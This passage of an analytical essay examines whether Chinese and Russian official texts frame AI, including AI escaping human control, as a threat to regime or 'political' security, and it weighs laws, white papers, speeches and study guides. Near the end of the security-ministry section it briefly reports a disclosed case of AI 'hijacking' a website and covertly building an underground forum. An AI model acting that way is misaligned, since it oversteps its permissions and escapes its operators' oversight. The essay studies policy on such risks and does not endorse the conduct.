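# Political security and AI risk in Chinese and Russian official doctrine

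## What it means to frame AI as a danger to a regime

China and Russia both treat artificial intelligence as a matter of national security. Their laws, strategies, speeches and newspaper commentary describe what AI might endanger and how the state plans to respond. Chinese leaders treat "political security", meaning the security of Communist Party rule, as the basis of every other kind of security. Russian leaders tie state security to sovereignty and a list of "traditional values". Officials see three main dangers in AI: it may produce politically harmful material, foreigners may control it, and it may come to act outside effective human direction, which Chinese writers call loss of control (失控).

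Harmful output and foreign control would clearly trouble a government that worries about its hold on power. Loss of control is less obviously a threat to a regime, because scientists who warn about it usually have humanity in mind, not any particular government. Yet a general secretary or a president presumably couldn't control a system that nobody can direct. The central question is whether official Chinese or Russian texts have ever described AI that escapes human control as a threat to the ruling party or its leader, or only as a threat to others. A ruler who saw such AI as a threat to their own power would have a selfish reason to restrain it, on top of any concern for the public.

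### Regime, state and humanity

In the standard Western account of national security, a state protects itself against external, mostly military threats. Nyman (2023), in *Towards a global security studies*, read 140 key Chinese texts from 1926 to 2022 and found two lasting differences. In the Chinese concept, security means protecting the party-state, not simply the state, and the threats do not come mainly from abroad. Scholars call what a security policy protects its "referent object", though "protected object" is plainer.

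Analysts use "regime security" to mean the survival in power of a ruling party or leader. Greitens (2025), in *China, Regime Security, and Authoritarian Collaboration*, argues that what Beijing calls "national" security is regime-centred and aims to preserve the socialist system, the authority of the Party leadership and Xi Jinping's place at the core of that leadership. Chinese officials have a close equivalent term, 政权安全, which they used during Xi's state visit to Vietnam in December 2023. The two sides agreed then to guard against "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that both governments associate with foreign influence. Greitens adds that the leaders of China and Russia both see the United States as a threat to their power at home as well as a military threat.

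State security, in the narrower sense, concerns a country's territory, its independence, and its ability to defend and feed itself. A country can keep all of these through a change of government. The safety of humanity concerns all people, whatever country they live in.

AI can endanger a regime, a state, or humanity separately. A chatbot that explains why one-party rule should end is a danger to the regime. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University institute that translates Chinese policy documents, says that *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* targets criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, among other outputs. Dependence on foreign chips is a danger to the state, since a rival could cut off the supply no matter who governs. The classic danger to humanity is an AI that repeatedly improves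 itself until it far surpasses human ability. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) reports that Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that such a process would end in catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures.

Chinese law makes it hard to separate the regime from the state. "National security" and "state security" are the same term in Chinese (国家安全), and Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law lists the state's power to govern alongside sovereignty, territorial integrity and the welfare of the people. In Decoding China's *Security*, a dictionary entry on the term, Hellström concludes that state security should ultimately be understood as security for the Party. That reading has considerable merit, but taken strictly it would settle the central question in advance, because every danger to anything on the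 list would count as a danger to the Party.

Chinese institutions sometimes distinguish threats to the regime from threats to the nation. According to Asia Society's *Security* (2024), Xi set up the Central National Security Commission to coordinate responses to domestic threats against the regime and foreign threats against the nation, and the police ministry has a Political Security Bureau that handles threats to party power. So it seems fair to require an explicit statement. Officials frame AI as a danger to the regime when they name the Party's rule, the political system or the leader as the thing at risk. A warning of global catastrophe does not qualify just because a reader can infer that the Party would fall too.

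A threat can also endanger a party's leader more than the party's rule. *The Chinese National Security State Emerges from the Shadows to Center Stage* (Cheung, 2020) describes how Xi accused five senior civilian and military figures, including a former head of domestic security, of conspiring in "political activities". If there was a plot, it threatened Xi far more than it threatened Communist rule. An AI system that helped one faction push out another would likewise threaten the losing faction more than the party's rule.

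### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which is about accidents, from security, which is about attackers. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines nuclear safety as preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation, and nuclear security as preventing and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. The online dictionary Multitran quotes both definitions under a single Russian term, ядерная безопасность. The UN Thesaurus entry *Nuclear Safety* gives the Chinese equivalent as 核安全, whose last two characters, *anquan* (安全), are the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security.

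*Anquan* has an even broader meaning when applied to AI. Sheehan points out that it can refer to the extreme risks that worry AI safety researchers, to the protection of models against hackers, or to "content security", the policing of politically sensitive material. Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice influences how readers understand the text. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) is titled "AI Security White Paper" in English, which suggests protection against hackers. But the passage on what *anquan* means for AI opens with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English speakers would call those worries safety concerns.

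At least one dispute depends partly on what *anquan* means. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about catastrophic risk. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville objects that ten of the seventeen had contributed to government standards, also issued in the name of *anquan*, that put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks. That is good evidence that the companies use the word for censorship, but weaker evidence that they meant nothing else by it in the pledge, since a company can care about both censorship and catastrophic risk. When the word alone is ambiguous, the reader has to check which agency drafted the text, what other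 hazards it lists, and what tests or penalties follow.

### Three meanings of control

"Control" causes similar trouble, in English as much as in Chinese.

Researchers who warn of loss of control fear that the people running an AI may become unable to direct it, correct it or switch it off. An expert committee of China's science ministry meant this kind of control in 2021, when it called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contains nearly the same phrase.

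A government may also want control over developers and over what their products publish. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a shifting balance between state control and growth. Companies are directly subject to this control. As Colville explains, they must file a model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before they can legally launch it.

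The framing also covers a country's control over its supply of technology. For years senior Chinese leaders called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that they had in mind national security and sovereign control over the technology, rather than obedient machines. A Chinese standard for generative AI has a clause with the same aim; CSET notes that it requires developers to assess the security of the hardware supply chain beneath their models. Russian officials express a similar concern when they talk of "sovereign AI", meaning foundation models that Russians build, train and control inside the country.

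A government can have one of these kinds of control without the others. It could own every data centre on its territory, censor every answer, and still be running a model that pursues goals nobody gave it. An imported model might obey its foreign operators perfectly, and officials in Moscow or Beijing might fear it for that reason. A promise to keep AI "controllable" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who is supposed to control what.

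### Which texts carry weight

A law carries more authority than a newspaper column, even when both count as official, so the table is ordered roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Law or decree | What the state requires and may punish | Why leaders wanted the rule, or how firmly officials will enforce it |
| Party resolution | What the leadership agreed on as a body | Who disagreed, or what the drafters meant by a vague phrase |
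| Leader's speech | What the leader wants a particular audience to hear | Private conviction |
| Ministry document | One agency's position and plans | The view of the top leadership |
| Party journal essay | What the Party's editors allow an author to argue | That the leaders agree, unless a leader is the author |
| Technical standard | Which risks experts and companies test for | What politicians fear |
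| State-media commentary | The message for the public at that moment | A settled policy |

Laws bind courts and companies, but in China the Party leads the state, so a Party resolution can carry more political weight than a statute. Russia has no ruling-party document of comparable standing. As president, Vladimir Putin signs the decrees that approve national strategies, so comparing a decree with a speech often means comparing what he signed with what he said.

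Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, explains why collective documents rank so high in China. Drafters of the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, receive several thousand suggested revisions over a year, and the final text reflects what the leadership could agree on. The Washington think tank CSIS calls this report arguably the most authoritative document in the Chinese system. However, Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, finds that no single document contains China's strategy, and traces it instead through ranked statements of consensus (the Party "line", then the "guideline", then the "policy") across many texts.

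Agreement often takes the form of a fixed phrase, or *tifa* (提法). Once the leaders adopt one, lower officials repeat it word for word to show their loyalty, a practice known as *biaotai* (表态). When many officials repeat a warning about AI, they may therefore be showing discipline more than worry. Word counts also mislead. Analysts made much of how often "security" appears in the 2022 Congress report, 91 times against 54 in the previous one, but Wang considers such counts within one document nearly worthless. Wang looks instead at where a phrase originated, whether other leaders take it up, and where it appears in major documents.

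New wording in a comparable text is a better signal. The newsletter AI Safety in China compared the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI with that of a similar session in 2018. It found that the later summary used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", which the government had not used about AI before, and specifically mentioned monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

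Lower-level documents may not represent the leadership's view. The science ministry committee's 2021 norms were soft law from a single ministry, and Sheehan cautions that they did not necessarily reflect the views of the Party leadership. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat a framework from China's most influential AI standards body as a guide to the thinking of technical experts and policy advisers rather than the Politburo. Standards are detailed, but companies may not follow them. In its introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

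Articles in state media also differ in authority. According to Wang, editorials in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, and articles under the byline "commentator" reflect views that the Central Committee has approved. They belong well above the bottom row, unlike a scholar's signed column. Articles under collective pen names fall in between, and specialists disagree about how authoritative they are. Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, classed the *People's Daily* pen name Zhong Sheng as "quasi-authoritative". The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) records that he later moved it down to the upper end of the non-authoritative sources. Wang still calls it authoritative, if often alarmist. Since experts disagree about even this familiar byline, a single commentary is weak evidence of official views.

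None of these texts shows directly what leaders believe. Wang explains that party members argue in internal channels (*neibu*, 内部) and the open press publishes the result. Public documents are decent evidence of what leaders will commit themselves to. Silence about a fear is much weaker evidence that leaders don't have it, since a party that feared losing its place to machines would have every reason to keep the fear internal. A loud warning doesn't prove sincere alarm either. Nyman treats security as a language that legitimates state power and directs money and policy, and an agency may want AI classified as a security problem simply to get the budget.

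### Four questions for any text

Greitens (2021) adopts a definition of grand strategy as a state's theory of how to "cause" security for itself, which works by identifying threats and proposing remedies. Official statements about AI can be read as small theories of the same sort, with four questions:

- What is in danger? The answer might be the leader, the party, the state, society or humanity. Often it is several of these in one sentence, and then the order and the verbs deserve attention.
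- Who or what causes the harm? A dissident with a chatbot, a foreign intelligence service and a system acting on its own are very different culprits. If a person is misusing an obedient tool, nobody has lost control of the AI in the operator's sense, however grave the result.
- What remedy do the authors propose? Filters on output point to worries about content, and domestic chips to worries about dependence. Shutdown procedures and tests for dangerous behaviour suggest that the drafters had the system itself in mind. The remedy can settle what *anquan* or "controllable" leaves vague.
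- Who is the audience? China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, but Sheehan notes that Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making, so the signature alone could not establish how worried they were. Statements in Chinese for Chinese listeners are harder to explain as diplomacy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes this point about scientists' speeches that nobody promoted abroad: whatever the motive, their main effect was on opinion at home. Domestic audiences bring distortions of their own, though. An official who speaks of "humanity" to foreign diplomats and of "the Party" to cadres may be flattering both.

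## Political security in China's national security concept

Xi Jinping introduced the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观) on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, which he chairs. Officials usually summarise it by calling the people's security the "purpose" (宗旨) of national security, political security its "root" (根本) and economic security its foundation, with military, technological, cultural and social security as safeguards and international security as a support. Either the purpose or the root could be read as the top priority. Which one is depends on what officials mean by political security, which they have become fairly explicit about.

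### What political security means

The fullest definition of political security is in a May 2025 white paper by the State Council Information Office (国务院新闻办公室), *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025). It was the first such document Beijing had released to the public, according to Goto (2025) in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*. The white paper defines the core of political security as the security of state power (政权安全) and of the political system (制度安全). It describes the most fundamental part as upholding the Communist Party's leadership and ruling position and the system of socialism with Chinese characteristics. The definition does not mention borders, foreign armies or public health. By this standard, a flood that killed thousands would be a failure of political security only if it also threatened the Party's hold on power.

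Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and secret police service. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an April 2024 article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, he adds a third element, the security of the official ideology, and calls political security the highest form of national security. He puts the practical work of protecting political security under the heading "anti-subversion". The ministry's officers are to defend the Party's ruling position, fight anyone who slanders the socialist system, and resist "erroneous" currents of thought.

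The 2015 National Security Law gives the formula legal force. Article 3 repeats Xi's ranking, and Article 15 commits the state to uphold the Party's leadership and the socialist system but does not define political security. The white paper's list of China's "core interests" begins with state power, as Article 2 of the law does. Chen counts more than 20 specialised security statutes, headed by this law, and over 110 other laws and regulations that contain security clauses.

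The public definition of political security protects the Party and the system, not Xi himself, and would still apply under a new general secretary. These texts present Xi as the guarantor of security. Chen calls the "Two Establishments", the slogan that fixes Xi as the Party's core and his thought as its guide, the greatest guarantee against every uncertainty. That view could easily lead officials to treat a threat to Xi as a threat to political security, and those in Chen's ministry probably do.

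The white paper's official English abstract is slightly softer than the Chinese text. The Chinese uses 根本, meaning root or foundation, which the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* translates as "root". The abstract uses "essential task", according to a Lokmat Times report on an analysis by the International Campaign for Tibet. That group, a persistent critic of Beijing, pointed out that the full text was available only in Chinese and inferred that the government was mainly addressing its own citizens. Xinhua's *China releases white paper on national security* (2025) listed a better international understanding of China's security among the paper's aims. Both could be right, since the Chinese text and the English abstract may have been meant for different readers. The definition of political security appears in the Chinese text, which makes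 it harder to dismiss as a message for foreigners.

### The Party, the people and the country as one community

According to Chen, Xi added to the formula in April 2018, telling the commission that the people's security, political security and the supremacy of the national interest form an "organic unity" (有机统一). If so, the people's security and political security can never conflict, and there is no need to rank one above the other.

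To support this, the white paper asserts that the nature of the Party and of the Chinese state makes the Party, the people and the country "one community" (一个共同体). It also predicts that without political security China would fall apart like "loose sand", national rejuvenation would be impossible, and nobody could protect the people's long-term interests.

The prediction is the more serious argument. Many people who dislike a government still fear what would follow its collapse, and China's twentieth-century history gives them reason to. But the prediction doesn't establish the unity, because some measures that protect the Party could harm the people even if its fall would be a disaster for them. For example, a local official who hides a chemical leak to prevent protests serves political security, at least for a while, but leaves residents breathing the chemicals. The Information Office also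 cites polls in which more than nine in ten Chinese respondents trust their government. The polls are evidence of approval, though how good depends on how freely people answer pollsters in a state that punishes dissent, and even a popular party can have interests of its own.

According to the document, no attempt to separate the Party from the people or set one against the other will ever succeed. Foreign analysts routinely distinguish between regime security and the safety of the population, but under the doctrine that distinction looks like the beginning of an attack.

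The white paper argues that if the Party falls, everyone suffers. A warning about uncontrolled AI would need the reverse inference, from a danger to everyone to a danger to the Party. The phrase "one community" would support that inference too, but it would do the same for earthquakes and asteroids, so it can't substitute for an explicit statement about AI.

A more useful passage concerns how risks spread. The drafters want officials to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, and to block the channels through which one kind of risk turns into another. They compare this process to cross-infection and want to stop non-political risks from growing into political ones. Chen's 2024 article contains a similar instruction. It gives officials a mechanism by which a bank failure, an epidemic or an AI accident could endanger the Party if people get angry and turn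 on those in charge. In this account, the threat to the Party is the public's reaction, which an AI system could provoke without escaping anyone's control.

### Regime protection or a wider concept

Most foreign specialists, including Greitens, read the concept as regime protection. Blanchette, in *Ideological Security as National Security*, describes it as a "highly expansionist political-ideological construct" that has absorbed nearly all of policymaking. His evidence includes an essay by Tang Aijun of the Central Party School, who accuses the West of trying to subvert the Party's hold on power by spreading "universal values" and proposes early-warning mechanisms for ideological risk. The Diplomat's *China's 2025 National Security White Paper* argues that the people's security is the declared final aim, but political security gets strong priority. Von Sydow (2025), in *Sources of instability*,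 finds that the white paper itself describes external threats more specifically than domestic ones, and detects an underlying worry about the foundations of stability at home.

Others put more weight on what the concept covers besides political security. Goto emphasises how broadly China defines national security and how extensive the white paper is as a result. Cheung, quoted by Blanchette, links the growth of the security state to China's ambition to be a leading world power, and sees its posture becoming offensive as well as defensive. A government concerned only with staying in power at home would not obviously need an offensive posture.

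The white paper gives the wider reading a fair amount of support. It reports the murder rate (0.44 per 100,000 people in 2024), the number of industrial accidents, average life expectancy and the concentration of fine particles in the air. It also discusses grain reserves, mineral exploration and the evacuation of citizens from dangerous countries. It would be unreasonable to call all of this a disguise for Party rule, even if good performance on every item helps the Party.

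These readings conflict less than they appear to, because the broad one is based on the list of fields and the regime-centred one on the order of priority among them. A ministry can care about air quality for its own sake and still put Party rule first when the two conflict. Blanchette and Greitens have the stronger case on priority, because the drafters explicitly tell officials to plan the other fields from the standpoint of political security. But that doesn't mean every hazard on the list was included because someone thought it could topple the Party.

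### How AI joined the list

Xi's formula covers AI only as part of science and technology. By April 2024, Chen was naming AI as a separate security field. He classed political, economic, military and territorial risks as traditional, and listed AI with biology and data among the non-traditional ones. A year later, the white paper listed twenty fields, with political security first and AI nineteenth, between biological security and data.

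AI's nineteenth place on the list probably reflects when it arrived more than how much it matters. The drafters say that the list changes as society develops, and data, which comes last, has its own statute and six management mechanisms.

The contexts in which AI appears elsewhere in the white paper are more informative. An early passage lists AI with quantum technology and biotechnology as sources of risks that are hard to foresee and could affect the national security and social stability of every country. Other passages describe AI as a technology in which China must become self-reliant, a subject for new legislation, and a field for international cooperation. The main passage on AI risk is under "emerging fields", where the white paper promises a system to supervise and evaluate AI security, similar to the one the Party's Third Plenum called for in July 2024.

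The passage on protecting the Party's ruling position is in a different part of the same chapter. It lists "anti-China forces" abroad, "colour revolutions" and "street politics" as threats and calls for a clean online environment, but it doesn't mention AI. The document doesn't explicitly connect the two subjects, though officials could easily have done so because it already had both a theory of how risks spread and a paragraph about online opinion.

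On 30 May 2023, Xi chaired a meeting on national security whose official summary mentioned political security and AI in the same sentence. Xinhua's English version, quoted in the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), calls for dedicated efforts to "safeguard political security" and to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence".

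The sentence lists protecting political security and governing AI as separate tasks. It does not describe AI as a threat to political security, or AI governance as a way to protect it. It groups AI with internet data, which suggests more concern with networks and information than with machines that disobey. The pairing still has some value as evidence, because the leadership singled out AI for attention at a national security meeting and placed it next to political security, which ranks above all other fields.

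The meeting's call to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" applied to national security as a whole, not specifically to runaway AI. The meeting took place on the same day that Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Associated Press reported the two events together. Nothing in the quoted wording indicates that the Chinese leadership was responding to the statement.

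When officials at that time did say what AI risk endangers, they named something broader than political security. The *Beijing Youth Daily*, which the Associated Press also quoted, reported a call to assess AI's potential risks and to safeguard "the people's interests and national security". Three years later, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), in the People's Daily (人民日报), attributed nearly the same words to Xi and described AI as a key variable for national security. The phrase has evidently become fixed. Under the unity doctrine it also covers the Party, but a writer who wanted to name political security could have used that term.

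### The security ministry on AI

The Ministry of State Security, whose job includes countering subversion, published an article on 16 November 2023 on how to resolve the national security challenges that AI brings. Akin's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists the risks as data theft, cyberattack, economic security, military security "and other risks", but does not name political security.

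The risks described here threaten the state and the economy. Data theft and cyberattack must involve people misusing AI or exploiting its weaknesses. The ministry proposed better laws, more global governance and a more modern security system, which are general enough to suit almost any technology. The how-to title suggests that the ministry was writing for a broad readership. The four named risks do not include a threat to Party rule, although the ministry may have had ideology in mind among the "other" risks.

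Chen was far more direct on 13 September 2026, writing in *中国网信*, the internet regulator's journal. The article's title, as given in Caixin's (财新网) *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), calls for a comprehensive security barrier around AI and for AI's healthy and orderly development. Many foreign readers learned of the article as a warning about American models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions only Chen's concern that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger critical infrastructure.

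That was his second point, after political security, which is reflected in the headline of Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The finance portal 金融界 published his six risks in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), and the table lists them in his order.

| Risk | What is in danger | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Political, institutional and ideological security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives who misuse generative AI |
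| Cyberattack | Critical information infrastructure | Countries and organisations that can automate hacking |
| Espionage and leaks | State data, trade secrets, personal information | Foreign spies, careless users of foreign AI, insecure agent tools |
| Technological monopoly | Other countries' access to AI and its supply chains | Countries that impose export controls and closed ecosystems |
| Social governance | Public order, users' trust, legal accountability | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions, laws that lag behind |
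| Warfare | The initiative on the battlefield | Armed forces with better algorithms |

Chen begins the first item with the spread of AI inside China, citing more than 500 million users of Chinese AI products by June 2026 and over 140 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) a day. He then says that enemies use deepfakes, generated text and images, and automated armies of commenters to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, waging a war over public opinion and cognition that "directly threatens" China's political, institutional and ideological security. This is an unambiguous ministry statement tying AI to subversion. Chen's 2024 article had discussed AI and anti-subversion in separate parts, but here he combines them in the first item on the list.

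In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) writes in his introduction to an English translation that such material could threaten the Party's leadership and governing position. Chen's own sentence on the risk uses the three abstract nouns and does not name the Party. Cowhig's gloss is still accurate, because the white paper defines political security as the Party's leadership and ruling position. The passage therefore meets the requirement of an explicit statement that AI can endanger the regime, and it comes from the minister responsible for protecting that regime.

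The AI in that passage does as its users tell it. The same is true of the cyberattack item, where Chen writes of fully automated attack and defence and of "AI versus AI", but a hostile country or organisation still chooses the target. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, adds that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either American model against China. Chen uses the two models as examples of what has become possible, and the danger he describes is to infrastructure. He doesn't argue that a successful attack on the power grid would cause political trouble, though it might well do so.

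The item on social governance comes closest to describing a danger that comes from the technology itself. Black-box algorithms can amplify prejudice, and when an automated system makes a bad decision it may be unclear who is responsible. These are familiar worries about fairness and liability, and much of the paragraph could have appeared in an EU policy document. None of the six items describes a system that resists correction or pursues its own aims.

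Chen proposes remedies that fit the culprits he identifies. In Cowhig's translation, he wants the country to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks, rely on its own technology, and treat security as the baseline for innovation. He also says that AI development must consider the well-being of all humanity, but he raises this when explaining what AI is for. He discusses the Party's security when explaining what enemies may do with AI.

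The order is easier to understand given that the readers of *中国网信* are officials who regulate the internet. Their daily work includes dealing with the AI-generated rumours that the minister says threaten the political system. English-language state media chose a different emphasis. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) focuses on regulation in its headline and on technology outpacing the law in the line beneath.

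Chen's job probably shaped his list of six risks as much as his audience did. In 2024 he described his ministry's tasks as five struggles, against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage. Each has a human opponent. A service organised to catch spies and subversives will tend to see them behind a new technology, so the absence of runaway systems from his list is weak evidence about what the rest of the leadership fears. According to Martin, the internet regulator released a new version of its own AI governance framework the next day, which listed "loss of control" among the core risks.

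The ministry itself came closer to that subject four days after Chen's article appeared, when it released details of a case that China News Service summarised in the headline *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (中新网, 2026). According to the headline, AI had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", something Chinese security officers normally associate with dissidents. The headline presents AI as the culprit, with no hostile force behind it.

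## The Third Plenum's call for an AI safety supervision system

In July 2024, the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for the supervision system mentioned in the 2025 white paper. A plenum is a full meeting of the committee, and the third in each five-year term usually deals with economic reform. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in the 2024 resolution, all to be achieved by 2029, and four mentions of AI.

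One of the four is a promise to set up an AI safety supervision system (建立人工智能安全监管制度). In the official English version, the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In the clause's twelve Chinese characters, the drafters did not specify who would supervise, which AI systems they had in mind, or what might go wrong. Analysts have had to infer what they meant from the clause's position in the resolution, the explanations that Party publishers gave officials, and what the government did next.

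### Two clauses in different parts of the resolution

The supervision clause is in item 51, in the resolution's part on national security, and shares a sentence with a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the meeting thereby classed AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Concordia, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, also points out that the official translators used "safety" here but "security" in some earlier documents.

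Floods and escaped pathogens kill people regardless of their politics, and officials respond to both with monitoring, warnings and emergency teams. The clause's position suggests that the drafters thought AI might need similar treatment, but it is much weaker evidence of which AI emergencies they expected. The nearby mention of cybersecurity is also ambiguous, because people carry out cyberattacks and the agency that oversees cybersecurity in China also polices speech.

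The clause on generative AI is in item 40, in the part on culture. According to the official English translation of the resolution, the Party will "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The sentence before it calls for integrated management of media communication and online public opinion. Item 38 covers responsibility for ideological work and "core socialist values", and item 41 covers making China's communication abroad more effective. This part of the resolution seems to treat generative AI as a new kind of publishing.

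The plenum also told officials to "improve" (完善) the mechanisms for generative AI but to "establish" (建立) the safety supervision system. The mechanisms already existed, since the internet regulator had issued rules for chatbots a year earlier. The use of "establish" suggests that the leadership didn't think those rules amounted to a safety supervision system.

Of the two remaining mentions of AI, one lists it as a strategic industry with aerospace, new energy and quantum technology, and the other names it as a field for international cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative. Neither mention is about safety or content.

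The resolution treats AI on two separate tracks, one for public safety and one for ideology and online opinion. The split may be partly bureaucratic, since different offices probably supplied the text for different parts. An official could also read the supervision clause politically, because the doctrine behind the whole national security part makes political security the root. But the drafters put the new supervision system under public safety, even though they had an obvious place for worries about AI and ideology and addressed those worries there.

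### What officials learned from the study guide

After a major resolution, Party publishers issue study guides that explain it to officials. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) drew foreign attention to one of these guides. The article quoted the guide's call to abandon "uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and reported its claim that AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind".

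Both phrases match question 97 of the guide 党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问, on why China needs to establish the supervision system. The guide appears in Chinese and English in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, published by Interpret: China, a CSIS translation project.

Both phrases are milder in Chinese than the English suggests. The Chinese text reads 人工智能攸关全人类命运, which means that AI has a vital bearing on the fate of all mankind, not that AI will determine it. The phrase opens a paragraph on why China should join and lead global AI governance, and the next topics are American standards, European rules and the British summit. The demand for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" appears in other paragraphs. The Economist added the "since" that joins the two ideas.

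The guide rejects 粗放增长, which Interpret: China translates literally as "extensive growth". This is a stock term in Chinese economics for growth that comes from using more resources instead of using them better. Officials have criticised this kind of growth for decades, usually because of waste and pollution. Here the guide says that it must not come at the expense of safety, in a paragraph about "high-quality development" that calls AI an important engine of that development. The guide also rejects "development first, governance later" and calls for both at the same time (边发展、边治理). This is a real commitment to regulate early, but the passage does not suggest slowing AI down.

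The guide is most specific about the dangers of AI when it discusses how fast the technology is developing. It says AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with deep effects on government management, economic security, social stability and global governance. It also warns that a disruptive technology may carry risks that are hard to foresee. It doesn't mention machines escaping control or the Party's hold on power. Question 97 names "the interests of the people and national security" as the things to protect.

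The guide's discussion of AI does not mention threats to the regime, but the guide covers them two questions later, under security in foreign affairs. There it tells officials to crack down on infiltration and subversion by hostile forces and to make every effort to safeguard the Party's leadership and ruling status.

The guide is also inconsistent about AI's place in the doctrine. Question 97 calls AI security an important part of the holistic national security concept. But the answer to question 95 lists sixteen fields of national security, from politics to biology, and AI is not among them.

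According to Interpret: China, teams at two publishing houses compiled the guide, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. The Economist relayed a report that Xi had edited it personally. If so, question 97 is a fair indication of his own view. Either way, it is the explanation the Party wanted its officials to learn.

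### Catastrophe, content or industry

Analysts disagreed about the supervision clause from the start. The Economist took it as a reference to AI's "potential to endanger humans" and thought that new restrictions on research might follow. Matt Sheehan, whom Bit Wise quotes, called it the clearest indication yet that concerns about AI safety had reached China's top leaders and that they intended to act. Sheehan's claim is more modest and easier to defend, since the Central Committee does not adopt resolutions that the leadership hasn't approved, but it does not specify which concerns had reached them.

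Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a consultancy's note to clients, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric lens". Its argument is good but incomplete. China's regulators had succeeded in controlling the internet, so they naturally extended the same methods to AI, and a Party with long experience of managing public discourse can easily imagine the political damage that unpredictable text might do. But Hutong based this reading on the generative AI clause and did not discuss the supervision clause, perhaps out of haste, since the note came out the day after the full resolution.

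Alex Colville of the China Media Project discussed both clauses that September, but presented the supervision system as "in line with" the goal of managing generative AI. The resolution doesn't connect the two clauses, which are eleven items apart, and the study guide's answer on the supervision system doesn't mention propaganda, public opinion or ideology.

Zhang and Li (2025), economists at the Institute of Industrial Economics of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offer a more mundane interpretation in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*. They agree that AI's security risks make the system necessary, but they also describe it as a way to remove institutional constraints, release new economic growth and modernise government. They want the state to take the lead, with markets and communities helping. Their emphasis on industry is unsurprising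 given their affiliation, and it fits the part of the study guide about high-quality development.

Of these readings, the content reading explains the supervision clause least well, though it describes the generative AI clause well. It is harder to choose between the catastrophe and ordinary regulation readings. The clause appears beside epidemics and disasters, which favours catastrophe, as does the remark about the fate of mankind. But the harms the guide lists are mostly the kind any ministry of industry or labour would worry about. Most likely the leadership wanted a system that could handle a wide range of harms, including some it could not yet describe, and left the details to others.

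On 12 August 2024, within a month of the plenum's resolution, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the internet regulator, gave Xinhua an interview about the plenum's consequences for cyberspace. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, which sounds like the supervision clause. The misuses he wanted to prevent were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. The official in charge of content regulation was therefore also taking up AI safety. That September, his own standards committee published a framework that listed content and safety risks together.

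### From a clause to institutions

The table sets out the main national steps that followed, in order of date.

| Step | Who is in charge | What is binding | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised national emergency plan, February 2025 | Party and government at every level | Officials have to prepare | AI safety, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | No agency assigned | Nothing directly | "Unprecedented" risks |
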